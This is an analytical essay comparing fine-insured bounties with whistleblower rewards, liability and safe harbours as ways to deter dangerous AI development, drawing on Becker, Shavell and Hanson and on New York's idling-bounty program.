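# Fine-insured bounties compared with whistleblower rewards, liability and safe harbours for AI safety

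## What an enforcement incentive consists of

A fine-insured bounty (FIB) is a legal scheme in which the state punishes violations with fines, insurers guarantee the fines, and private parties who prove a violation collect a bounty. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it as a replacement for most criminal punishment. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* dates the proposal to a January 2018 blog post and lists a 2023 essay that applied it to dangerous AI research.

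Governments already have other ways to get people to follow safety rules without constant monitoring. A whistleblower reward is a payment from a public agency to an informant, usually a percentage of the penalty the agency collects. Whistleblower protection bars employers from retaliating against people who report and gives those people a remedy if it happens, but it doesn't pay them for the report. Liability makes a party pay for harm it causes, and a compulsory insurance law requires the party to buy cover for that liability. A safe harbour shields a party from liability or prosecution if the party meets stated conditions. All of these are enforcement incentives in that they change what someone stands to gain or lose by breaking a rule, running a risk, or telling the authorities about either.

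### Five choices

Whoever designs an enforcement incentive must decide what triggers it, who detects the trigger, who pays, who receives the money, and how large the amount is. These choices differ widely across three familiar arrangements.

| | Speeding fine | Lawsuit after a car crash | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A broken rule | An actual harm | A risk |
| Who detects | Police | The victim | The tax authority |
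| Who pays | The driver | The driver or the driver's insurer | The polluter |
| Who receives | The treasury | The victim | The treasury |
| Amount | A fixed schedule | The victim's loss | The harm to expect on average |

The choice of trigger matters most for a near miss, an event that did limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe. If only harm triggers a penalty, the responsible party is penalised very little for a near miss, whereas the penalty for breaking a rule can be the same whether or not the catastrophe happened.

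Private parties, not only officials, can detect violations. In a fine-insured bounty, a bounty hunter gathers evidence of a violation, proves it in court and earns a payment for doing so. American law has a similar, older arrangement called *qui tam*, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf in return for a share of the recovery. In both cases, the offender's payment and the detector's reward are set separately, and the offender normally pays more than the detector receives.

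A court in an ordinary lawsuit tries to set damages equal to the victim's loss. It can sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. How far a penalty should exceed the loss depends on how often offenders escape.

### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, treats the offender as an ordinary decision-maker. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write G for the gain over the best lawful alternative, f for the fine and p for the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is then

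p × U(G − f) + (1 − p) × U(G).

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to G − pf. The penalty deters that person when pf is greater than G.

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. Someone who would gain $80 from the offence refrains, but someone who would gain $150 goes ahead. To deter the second person, the state can raise the fine above $1,500 or the chance of conviction above 15 per cent.

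Raising the chance of conviction, p, costs more than raising the fine, f, because it takes more police, judges and court time. A fine transfers money from the offender to someone else, so Becker puts its social cost at about zero apart from collection. Prison, by contrast, harms the prisoner and also costs taxpayers money. If offenders responded only to the product pf, the cheapest policy would be to let p fall towards zero and raise f to match.

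Doubling the fine looks like an imperfect substitute for doubling detection, at least for street crime in the 1960s. Becker himself cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven felonies, using figures by US state, in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect on the number of offences than the severity of punishment did. He infers that offenders have a taste for risk, but it may instead be that would-be offenders have a better idea of how often people get caught than of what the sentence will be. Companies with lawyers may behave differently.

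Stigler adds that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Very large fines also make wrongful convictions more harmful. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence too, because staying honest then gives people less protection from punishment.

Becker's p also depends on somebody having a reason to look for violations. Stigler argued that an enforcement agency needs incentives to enforce efficiently as well as a mandate, and he thought most agencies lacked such incentives. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over fur and textile labels, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. The commission had no criterion for judging whether that was too much enforcement or too little. Payment by results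 is one possible way to provide the incentive, which is why the choice of recipient is one of the five choices.

### Offenders who cannot pay

Suppose the person who stands to gain $150 owns only $1,200. The state sets the fine at $1,600, which should be enough to deter the offence at a one-in-ten chance of conviction. But this person can lose at most $1,200, so the expected punishment is $120, which is less than the $150 gain. Raising the fine further would not increase the expected punishment.

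Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the penalty or damages it owes. Amounts above its assets do not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied this to accidents. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Large firms can also be judgment-proof, because the test is whether a party's assets cover the harm it could cause. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build a plant that it ought not to build, since most of the expected loss falls on other people, and it may then spend too little on safety.

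Shavell showed why such a party often will not buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 buys full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have borne. A party that is indifferent to risk will therefore buy no cover, and a risk-averse one will buy it only if its assets exceed some threshold.

The state can respond by making insurance compulsory. The premium then brings the expected harm back into the party's decision about whether to engage in the activity. The requirement's effect on care is less certain. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it tends to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to dilute it when they cannot. For example, a fully insured utility has little financial reason to train its operators if its insurer cannot observe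 how well they are trained.

Another response is to charge for the risk rather than the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage if it happened, but it could easily pay a tax of $10,000, the expected value of the damage, every time it polluted. To set that tax, somebody has to know the probability of damage.

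### Strict liability and negligence

When harm is the trigger, the law must still define which harms create liability. Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it must pay only for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

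Under strict liability, a court must establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also determine what reasonable care would have been and what care the defendant took, which is hard if the technology is new or the relevant conduct left no trace. When accidents happen despite reasonable care, the party that caused them pays under strict liability but not under negligence. Negligence therefore gives that party too little reason to consider whether to engage in the activity at all, or how often.

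Negligence has its own advantage when assets are small. Suppose an accident would do $100,000 of harm, and a $4,000 precaution would cut the chance of it from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $8,000 of expected harm.

Under strict liability, a party that takes the precaution still faces the remaining 2 per cent risk, so spending $4,000 reduces its chance of losing everything it owns by 8 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if it owns more than $50,000. Under negligence, the same $4,000 removes the liability altogether, a reduction of 10 points, which is worthwhile for anyone who owns more than $40,000. A party with $45,000 therefore takes the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proved the general version of this result. A party with $30,000, however, skips the precaution under both rules.

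### Before the harm or after it

Liability applies after harm occurs, while regulation sets rules in advance that a party must follow whether or not anything goes wrong. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them for it, and what each system costs to run. Liability tends to be cheaper to run because courts examine conduct only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to examine it all the time.

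Shavell (1983) expresses the first three mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each party knows how much harm its own accident would do. The regulator knows only how these harms are distributed across the parties, so it must set a single standard, which suits a party of average risk. Safer parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

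Liability lets each party use its own knowledge, but it weakens the incentive when a party might not be sued or couldn't pay for all the harm. A party with assets y and a probability q of being sued for a harm h acts as though the harm were q × min(h, y). If the harm is $1 billion, the party has $100 million in assets and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, it acts as though the harm were $50 million, a twentieth of the actual amount.

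In the model, it is usually best to combine a regulatory standard with liability. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard than it would need without liability, and liability pushes the more dangerous parties to exceed it. But if parties' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability doesn't lead any party to do more than the standard requires.

Developers of advanced AI know far more than any authority about what they are building, which favours liability. But the worst harms people worry about could exceed any company's assets, and some could be hard to trace to their source, which favours rules set in advance. Such rules work only to the extent that someone can notice when a developer breaks them.

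### Who can see a violation

A developer that trains a model beyond a permitted limit, skips a required test or hides a worrying result does so on its own computers, where the violation is harder to see than smoke from a factory. The evidence may consist of some logs and a conversation between colleagues, and a regulator that does not know a test took place will not ask for the results. Victims are often the best detectors of ordinary accidents, as Shavell observes, but not when they are unaware of their exposure, as with an odourless carcinogen. People at risk from an unreleased AI system are in a similar position. Detection therefore depends on the developer's staff and contractors, who may know of risks that nobody outside can see.

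Protection and reward affect an informant's incentives differently. Suppose an engineer could report a violation but expects to lose her job for it. Protection reduces that loss, and a complete remedy leaves her as well off as if she had kept quiet. A reward can leave her better off than if she had kept quiet. It can also tempt someone with no strong feelings about the violation, for better or worse. A legislature can enact either one without the other, so an informant may be entitled to a large payment but not to her old job, or the reverse.

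Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* describes programmes that reward members of the public or approved researchers for identifying problems in powerful AI systems. For example, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest awarded prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. Despite the similar name, these bounties differ from fine-insured bounties on almost all of the five choices. An AI safety bounty rewards finding a flaw in the system, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The company offers the money voluntarily, sets the amount and judges the entries, and it may require participants to keep what they found private. No fine or insurer is involved. Under Hanson's scheme, a bounty hunter would have to prove a violation in court, against a developer with strong reasons to contest it.

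## The fine-insured bounty, as proposed by Robin Hanson and applied to AI

*Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (Hanson, 2018) proposes changing who looks for crimes, who prosecutes them and what happens to offenders afterwards. Legislatures would still decide which acts are crimes, courts would still decide who is guilty, and the state would still decide how much effort each crime deserves.

Hanson starts with the ordinary lawsuit, in which one private party sues another for cash. Lawsuits work well when the harm is small and accidental and the injurer has local ties, because the victim can find the injurer, the evidence and the money. Hanson notes in his lecture slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, that they work badly against people who specialise in hiding all three. Ancient societies dealt with such people through torture, slavery and the collective liability of clans.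 Modern states hire police and prosecutors and give them special powers, but restrain them with juries and rules of evidence because people don't entirely trust them. Hanson objects that these employees can still protect one another through a "blue wall of silence", the refusal of police officers to report their colleagues. He wants many parties to compete for large cash bounties, which they could also earn by exposing crimes by other enforcers.

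### How a case would run

Everyone must hold insurance against legal liability, up to a high limit. Hanson suggests a limit of at least a few million dollars in the 2018 post, and in the slides one high enough to cover perhaps 99 per cent of fines. An insurer qualifies by showing that it can pay. It can drop a client only at a renewal date that both sides know in advance.

The client and insurer set the terms of their own contract. A client can lower the premium by accepting a curfew, wearing an ankle bracelet, letting the insurer read their email, or sharing liability with friends for one another's convictions. The two sides can also agree in advance on the punishment for a conviction, which Hanson would allow to include prison, torture, exile and even death. In *Who Vouches For You?*, he describes this as each person choosing their own constitutional rights.

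Suppose a workshop owner tips solvent into a river at night. A bounty hunter buys a photograph from an angler, pays a laboratory to test the water and takes the case to court, all at her own expense. If she convinces the court, the owner's insurer pays the fine. The state pays her bounty from the fine, may compensate people downstream, and keeps the rest. The insurer can then take whatever action against the owner their contract allows. If she loses, she earns nothing. In either case, she is liable for any harm she did during the investigation.

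Hanson leaves open who gets the case when two hunters have evidence of the same crime. It might go to whoever files first, or to the first hunter who has a good chance of winning according to a betting market. He also says he isn't sure how to handle privacy. Hunters might get extra powers to get past privacy protections, and perhaps a temporary exclusive right to the evidence they collect.

Under Hanson's proposal, going without insurance is the only crime with an official punishment other than a fine. He wants that punishment to be severe enough to make the offence rare. Someone with a long criminal record might be able to afford cover only by agreeing to live on an isolated work farm, unless taxpayers subsidise the premium. A commenter on the summary objected that this makes people's right to freedom depend on paying a premium. Hanson's reply to such worries is that societies already lock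 these offenders up, and that a subsidy would at least show who gets how much help.

Police and prosecutors could no longer ignore jaywalking or go easy on the mayor's friends, because somebody else would collect the bounty. Only judges would keep much discretion, over guilt and perhaps over the fine and bounty in a particular case, so the scheme depends heavily on them. A reader of the 2018 post replied that many judges have let offenders off because of political or ethnic sympathy, and that a profit motive multiplies any injustice already in a system. Hanson concedes that people may like having laws on the books that nobody fully enforces, and that his scheme would take that away.

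### The formula for the fine

Hanson (2019), in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, sets the fine at the social harm of one more crime of the same type, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. With H for the harm, p for the chance and E for the enforcement cost, the fine is

F = H/p + E.

Suppose dumping the solvent does $20,000 of harm, hunters catch one such offence in four, and they spend $10,000 per conviction, including the cost of failed searches. The fine is then (4 × $20,000) + $10,000 = $90,000. Someone who dumps solvent pays a quarter of that on average, or $22,500 per offence, which equals the $20,000 of harm plus the $2,500 average cost of hunting.

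A person who gains more than $22,500 from the offence will still commit it, and the formula allows for that. The aim is to make the insurer and client together bear the full cost of the crime. Hanson argues that the state can then stop prescribing how to prevent it, because the insurer and client have an incentive to find the cheapest method themselves.

Somebody still has to estimate p, which is difficult because undetected crimes don't appear in statistics. Hanson proposes a method in his slides. Everyone keeps private records for about ten years and chooses one of four or so levels of privacy. The state divides the country into perhaps 100 regions, and once in each period it picks one at random and forces everyone there to accept the lowest level of privacy. Before the draw, traders in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, forecast each region's crime rate both if it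 is selected and if it isn't. The ratio of the first forecast to the second is roughly 1/p. If traders expect 400 thefts to be detected in a region if it is selected and 100 if it isn't, hunters normally catch about a quarter of thefts, so p is about 1/4.

This might work for theft, but a forbidden AI training run would be a rare event at a few companies, so traders would have very little information to trade on. The state could instead open the records of one randomly chosen developer, but it would then be running inspections, which Hanson wanted to leave to private parties.

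### Why the bounty should be much smaller than the fine

A larger fine makes clients and insurers work harder to prevent crimes, while a larger bounty makes hunters search harder for them.

Becker and Stigler proposed in 1974 that enforcers keep the fines they collect, which makes the reward equal to the fine. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly the better choice in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. Private enforcement loses a saving available to a public agency, which can raise a fine and spend less on detection, as in Becker's model. When enforcers keep the fine, raising it attracts more enforcement, so the saving disappears.

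Hanson's own argument for setting the fine above the bounty is based on free entry into hunting. If hunting pays well, more people take it up, until the average hunter spends about as much on a case as the bounty is worth. The harm from a crime therefore includes roughly one bounty's worth of hunting for every conviction, and the fine has to cover that as well as the direct harm.

He also thinks that the gap between the fine and the bounty should be large relative to the fine. If the state raised the bounty for reporting solvent dumping to $80,000 and hunters then caught every offence, the formula would give a fine of $20,000 + $80,000 = $100,000, and four-fifths of the social cost of each offence would be the cost of catching it. Legalising the dumping would cut the social cost per offence from $100,000 to $20,000, so society would be better off unless offences rose more than fivefold. Hanson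 makes an exception for cases where the number of crimes depends strongly on the fine. People who fear that one forbidden training run could end in catastrophe presumably believe that AI is such a case, though the direct harm would then also be so large that hunting costs would hardly matter.

A gap between the fine and the bounty can lead someone to manufacture crimes. If the bounty exceeds the fine, an offender and a hunter can stage an offence and share the profit. If the fine exceeds the bounty plus any compensation, the state profits from each conviction and may come to welcome offenders. To address the second problem, Hanson proposes separating the officials who set fines from those who spend the revenue, which he considers feasible in modern governments.

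### Secret settlements

In the original solvent example, the fine is $90,000 and the bounty is $10,000, equal to the hunters' costs. The hunter with the photograph and the laboratory report can earn $10,000 in court, or she can offer to stay silent if the owner's insurer pays her $50,000. Any payment between $10,000 and $90,000 leaves both the hunter and the insurer better off than a conviction would.

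Hanson lists several obstacles to such deals. The insurer can't know whether another hunter will come forward with the same evidence, perhaps having bought it from the first. The hunter may be bluffing, and recording the conversation to create the proof she lacks. Even a hunter who has the evidence can come back for more money, so the insurer will want to spread the payments over time. He concludes that hunters would on average get much less than the fine from these deals. But if the state wants the fine to be much larger than the bounty, such as more than three times as large, he thinks it must prohibit the deals and most other contact between hunters and insurers.

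Because contact is banned, a hunter who sees that someone is about to commit a crime can't sell a warning to that person's insurer, though everyone would gain if she could. She does better to wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson reluctantly accepts this, in what he calls a partial reversal of his earlier view of blackmail. He expects insurers to do most of the prevention themselves.

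Hanson makes an allowance for amateurs, who come across evidence in ordinary life. They could evade the ban more easily than professionals, but he may not want to stop them, because they spend little on hunting and so add little to the social cost of the crime.

Quiet settlements are hard to accept for AI. The person most likely to have evidence against a developer is an employee who came across it at work, and Hanson would class her as an amateur. When she settles over a barrel of solvent, the harm has already happened and the deal only transfers money, whereas a training run continues after she settles. The developer may have to pay her enough to regret the violation, but her silence also gives it time to finish the run.

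Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives an example of the same problem in which a hunter discovers a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, but the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million for silence. If the hunter accepts, he receives $5 million more than the bounty and the laboratory pays $35 million less than the fine. The site describes this as a serious threat to the scheme, though one that careful design can discourage.

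Insurers might also suppress evidence without being approached by a hunter. In a short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, a tipster sells an insurer documents that show dangerous shortcuts at a biotechnology company. The insurer uses them to set premiums for the company's recruits but doesn't go public because the proof is incomplete. According to rumour, it eventually sells the evidence to the company's founder for much more than it paid. The documents never reach a court, but the company does go bankrupt. One would-be recruit attributes this to insurers, who would cover new staff only under aggressive monitoring, which drove the staff away.

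### The AI version

*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a short 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical $1,000 fine in Arkansas for anyone who tries to advance the state of AI, paid directly to whoever reports them. The reward grows with the size of the team, because an employee who reports a whole team collects $1,000 for each member. The essay carries the label "Hare-brained scheme" and describes the $1,000 figure as arbitrary and very low.

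The argument for using bounties here is partly that it's hard to build a new AI system without anyone suspecting it, and under this scheme even a suspicion can affect the price of insurance. Just as a driver who runs red lights pays more for car insurance, someone with a history of buying GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, might pay more for cover against an AI fine. The essay also argues that few people can advance AI and that nearly all of them have other attractive careers, so the prospect of a fine should be enough to redirect them. It adds that voters may enjoy a law that lets ordinary people make a living by catching some of the best-paid workers in the country.

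The essay presents the fine's reach beyond Arkansas as an advantage. A Massachusetts resident could incur the fine while on holiday in Arkansas, and a large enough bounty might lead bounty hunters to bring outsiders into the state deliberately. Hanson would make these hunters pay for any harm they did, and a legislature would surely have to decide whether a visitor can owe a fine for work that was legal at home.

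Extinction Bounties, a pseudonymous website, develops the idea at greater length. In *The Goal*, it proposes fines for research that risks human extinction, with AI as the main example. Current models and products built on them would be legal, but training a more powerful model would probably be illegal. Whoever first exposed a violation would claim the entire bounty.

Hanson would make insurance compulsory for everyone, but Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* argues that this would be overkill for a law that most people could never break by accident. It finds no decisive argument for or against requiring it for particular professions, such as software engineers. It expects careful, well-paid people to buy cover voluntarily, and proposes ordinary jail for anyone who still can't pay the bounty.

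Making insurance voluntary removes much of what made Hanson's scheme distinctive. Compulsory insurance ensures that someone pays the full fine and that there is always money for the bounty. If cover is voluntary, the people with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof parties shows. Jail could deter those people, but it doesn't fund a bounty, so hunters would have less reason to pursue them. The site says hunters would probably still find it worthwhile because the targets are well paid, and suggests that offenders could work off their fines remotely from jail. A separate question is whether insurers would be willing and legally able to cover these fines.

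### The chance that someone talks

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* introduces the scheme with a hypothetical $1,000 fine for littering, paid to the first person who reports it. In this example, people buy $50 cameras, catching litterers becomes a business, and the detection rate approaches 100 per cent. But litterers act in public, whereas a camera outside a data centre records nothing about the model inside, so the case for near-certain detection in AI depends on insiders.

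Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* compares the insiders' position to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does best by betraying the others. As the group grows, the chance that somebody informs rises towards certainty. If each of n people independently has a probability p of informing, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of informing, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 63 per cent. If each person's chance is 3 per cent, the chance of a leak is 95 per cent. For a group of ten at 1 per cent each, it is about 10 per cent.

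These figures depend on people deciding independently, which colleagues seldom do. They share a manager, a mission and often a financial stake in the company, which hired them partly because they believed in the work. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten everyone is loyal and has a 0.1 per cent chance of informing, while in the tenth morale has collapsed and each person's chance is 29.1 per cent. The average is still 3 per cent, but a loyal company of 100 people leaks less than 10 per cent of the time. Across all ten companies, the average chance of a leak is about 19 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if every person independently had a 3 per cent chance of informing. In general, for a given average, the more loyalty varies between companies, the lower the chance that a randomly chosen company leaks.

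A company can also reduce n. If 100 people work on a project but only eight know that it exceeds the legal limit, and each of them has a 3 per cent chance of informing, the chance of a leak is 22 per cent.

However, rewarding only the first informer encourages leaks by making each person's decision depend on what others might do. An engineer who would never have reported her employer may do so once she thinks a colleague is about to, because the colleague would take the reward and she might be fined herself. A rumour could therefore set off a rush to report, like a run on a bank. Employees might stay silent for years and then report within an afternoon, which a fixed p can't represent. By the same reasoning, a company could protect itself by convincing its staff that nobody else will talk.

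Nobody has measured p for a forbidden AI project. The site cites very large awards to whistleblowers in the United States as proof that even the best-hidden conspiracies reliably leak. Those awards show that some conspiracies leak, but the ones that stayed secret are missing from the record. Even after a leak, a conviction requires someone to turn the informer's knowledge into proof that satisfies a court.

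### From $82 billion to $1 million a day

How large should the fine be if the harm is human extinction? Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death when they assess regulations. Recent figures include $12.5 million at the Federal Emergency Management Agency and $13.7 million at the Department of Transportation. The site rounds down to $10 million and multiplies by the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025. For an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is

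$10,000,000 × 8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = $82 billion.

A one-in-10,000 chance gives $8.2 trillion. Both figures leave out future generations, and each is only the H term in Hanson's formula for the fine. If hunters caught half of all violations, the fine for the one-in-a-million act would be $164 billion before enforcement costs.

The fine is easy to calculate once the probability of harm is known, but that probability is hard to estimate. If experts' estimates of the danger of a training run differed by a factor of 1,000, their proposed fines would differ by the same factor, and a court would have no obvious way to choose between them. Hanson wants the state to set fines by type of crime, so a legislature would probably have to choose one figure and apply it to everybody.

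The site itself concludes that these sums are far too large to be credible. It suggests a fine of $1 million instead, based on what it would take to change a career decision. It argues that a gifted student with many good options would not choose a job likely to bankrupt her within weeks, even if the fine was less than the harm.

Hanson's formula makes the offender bear the cost of the harm, whereas the $1 million figure only has to outweigh the offender's gain, as in Becker's condition for deterrence. Suppose a researcher would earn $500,000 a year more on a forbidden project than in her best lawful job. If the chance of conviction is 60 per cent a year, a single $1 million fine would cost her $600,000 on average, which is more than she would gain, so it deters her. The same fine would not deter a founder who expects to make $100 million.

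To address that problem, the site proposes letting hunters file again. Each claim would name the date or period of the violation, and if the project continued, the same hunters could use what they already knew to bring another claim. In the extreme case, the fines would come to $1 million per person per day. At that rate, a laboratory with 100 staff would owe $100 million a day and would still reach $82 billion after 820 days. With 1,000 staff, it would take 82 days. The fines would stop accumulating when the work stopped.

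Daily fines don't solve the problem of people who cannot pay. A researcher with $5 million has nothing left after the fifth day, so later fines add nothing except perhaps time in jail. The threat is greater for companies and investors, which have more to lose. It may be weakest for people convinced they are doing good. The site acknowledges in *The Goal* that some developers might regard building a superintelligent AI as a moral duty, and we can learn little about them from a salary comparison.

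### When the informer gets the whole fine

In the Arkansas essay, the informer receives the entire fine, as under the littering law. Hanson wants the informer to get much less. This choice involves a trade-off, which is easiest to see in the solvent example with the fine held at $90,000.

| | Bounty of $10,000 | Bounty of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret payments that suit both hunter and insurer | $10,000 to $90,000 | None |
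| Offender's loss if a friend files the claim and hands back the bounty | $80,000 | Nothing |
| Competing hunters' spending per conviction | About $10,000 | About $90,000 |

Paying the hunter the whole fine prevents secret settlements. A hunter who can earn $90,000 in court won't accept less for her silence, and nobody will offer her more. Extinction Bounties traces this point to Becker and Stigler, who argued that an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to take a smaller bribe.

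But a lone offender can then report himself and get back the $90,000 he pays, so the fine does not deter anyone who is sure of reporting first. The Arkansas essay acknowledges in a parenthesis that this makes the offence a lot easier to get away with.

Hanson's answer is to pay no bounty when the criminal quickly confesses or the insurer quickly turns him in. He would also lower the fine, because the crime is then nearly certain to come to light and there is no hunter to pay. Setting p to 1 and E to zero in the solvent example gives a fine of $20,000. The owner can confess and pay $20,000, or keep quiet and pay $22,500 on average, so he confesses. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two general advantages of encouraging confession. The authorities save the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a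 certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

The discount must be limited to owners who confess quickly. If it never expired, an owner would keep quiet and confess only when he heard that a hunter was asking questions. The discount also does little for extinction risks, because the reduced fine for a one-in-a-million gamble would still be $82 billion.

If the bounty equals the fine, an owner can get around a rule that denies the bounty to offenders who report themselves. The owner can ask a friend to file the claim and return the money, and a court will struggle to tell this friend from a real hunter. Hanson's gap between the fine and the bounty makes the rule enforceable, because the same trick then costs the owner $80,000 and confessing is cheaper.

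Extinction Bounties takes nearly the opposite view and calls payment to oneself a feature. *The Gist* tells the story of a drug dealer who learns of a new $100,000 bounty. He and his two runners submit all their records through an encrypted "dead drop" that the police run with an escrow company, and a paralegal passes them the money to keep them anonymous. They get their own fines back, become immune from other informers, and collect $1.7 million for the conviction of 17 other people. The possibility that any member may take this way out at any time is meant to break up criminal groups.

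Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* adds that the manoeuvre works only once. The offender acquires a record, his premiums rise, and hiring him would raise insurance costs unacceptably for an employer in the same industry. It also argues that early confession benefits society because staying hidden is a further harm.

The reply is reasonable for littering but much weaker for catastrophic risks. If a single training run could be disastrous, a rule that each person can break once without a net fine offers little protection. The reply also depends on insurers and employers to impose the real penalty, although the site doesn't require anyone to be insured. Worse, a founder could recruit 50 people to a forbidden project, keep careful records and then report them all. At $1 million each, he would collect $50 million from them and get his own fine back. The site discusses a mole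 who joins an existing project planning to do this, and says he would struggle to prove that he wasn't just an opportunist. But damage to his reputation may not deter a founder who would gain $50 million.

The site is inconsistent about the size of the bounty. In its hush-money example, the bounty is a fifth of the fine, which would make self-payment expensive but bring back the problem of secret settlements. A legislature could choose an intermediate share, but it would then face a milder form of both problems.

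### False accusations

A bounty rewards anyone who can obtain a conviction, including someone who fabricates the evidence. Hanson would make faking evidence a serious crime, and other hunters could earn a bounty for exposing it. He also expects courts to remain sceptical of both sides. Compulsory insurance helps innocent defendants too, because every accused person has a wealthy insurer with a reason to fight the case, so no hunter can win just by outspending the defendant.

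To discourage weak claims, *Extinction Bounties* relies mainly on the rule that hunters earn nothing without a conviction. The rule deters hopeless claims, but some weak ones would still be profitable. If the bounty is $10 million and a case costs $200,000 to bring, a claim with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $500,000 on average. A hunter with enough capital could bring dozens of these and expect to profit. Some defendants would prefer to settle, and a reader of *Who Vouches For You?* compared the scheme to the "filing mills" that extract money from American businesses with frivolous disability-access claims. Hanson's ban on deals between hunters and insurers would cut off income from settlements, if it could be enforced.

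He also suggests that once competition has reduced the danger of officials colluding, the state could do without juries and accept a lower standard of proof. This is hard to reconcile with his call for scepticism. The evidence in an AI case may be mostly logs and messages, which an insider could alter, and the defendant could owe millions. Both are good reasons to keep the standard of proof high, even though fewer hunters would then find a case worth bringing.

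### An offence without a clear definition

The Arkansas law applies to anyone "attempting to push the state of AI forward". That could include a doctoral student with a new training method, or a researcher trying to make existing systems safer. Extinction Bounties narrows the offence to roughly training models more powerful than existing ones, but says that the details can, and probably should, stay "a little fuzzy".

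One advantage of a vague offence is that a developer can't design a project to fall just outside it. Vagueness also frightens people away from the boundary, which is the purpose of the law for those who want all frontier research to stop. But *The Catches* names over-deterrence as perhaps the biggest concern with the scheme, and warns that large fines and poorly defined violations could discourage beneficial work, including work on safety. It calls for careful policy design, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberately vague offence.

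A fine of $1 million per person per day would stop most researchers from doing work that had even a small chance of being ruled illegal, whether or not the work was dangerous. A researcher who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a court would find her work illegal faces an expected fine of $10,000 for each day she does it, and a team of ten faces $100,000 a day.

Hanson anticipated a general form of this problem. He warns that careless liability rules can cause great harm, such as excessive caution about product safety, and that his scheme makes it more important to set them well, because it enforces every law and insurers can pay larger sums. He thinks societies that set liability reasonably well now could continue to do so. That is a bigger assumption for AI, where legislatures have little experience to draw on, than for theft.

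A legislature could define the offence by something measurable, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Hunters could prove a violation from chip logs and electricity bills, and a safety researcher who worked with small models would know she was within the law. However, dangerous work below the threshold would carry no fine, and developers would have a strong reason to build more capable models with less computation.

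## When informers are paid out of fines: New York's idling law and laboratory cartels

Nobody appears to have implemented a complete fine-insured bounty system. The closest working example is in New York City, which fines companies whose trucks and buses idle and pays part of each fine to the person who filmed the vehicle. The city's scheme has fines and bounties but no insurers. Economists have also run laboratory price-fixing games in which players who inform on each other collect the fines. The experimenters can count every violation, including those that nobody reports.

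### Three minutes of video

New York's ban on idling for more than three minutes dates from around the first Earth Day in 1970. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that the city seldom enforced it before the late 2010s, even though a bounty was technically available. The bounty began to have an effect only after the City Council ordered the Department of Environmental Protection to let the public take part.

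The department sets out the procedure on its page for the *Citizens Air Complaint Program*. A citizen films a truck or bus for just over three minutes, or just over one minute beside a school or park. The video must carry a time stamp and show the licence plate and the company's name, and the engine must be audible or the exhaust visible. The citizen uploads it within 90 days, and at least two reviewers check it. If they accept it, the department issues a summons and argues the case before the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, the city's tribunal.

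The citizen receives 25 per cent of the penalty, or $87.50 of a $350 fine in the example the New York City Mayor's Office gave when it announced its *Campaign to End Idling*. Fines for repeat offences can reach $2,000. If the department declines a case, it may let the citizen pursue it alone, and the share then rises to 50 per cent, according to testimony summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of the Citizens Air Complaint Program (CACP)* (2024). In both cases, the citizen is paid only after the company pays the fine.

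| Year | Citizen complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 9,070 |
| 2020 | 9,569 |
| 2021 | 12,267 |
| 2022 | 48,979 |
| 2023 | 82,615 |
| 2024 | 124,330 |

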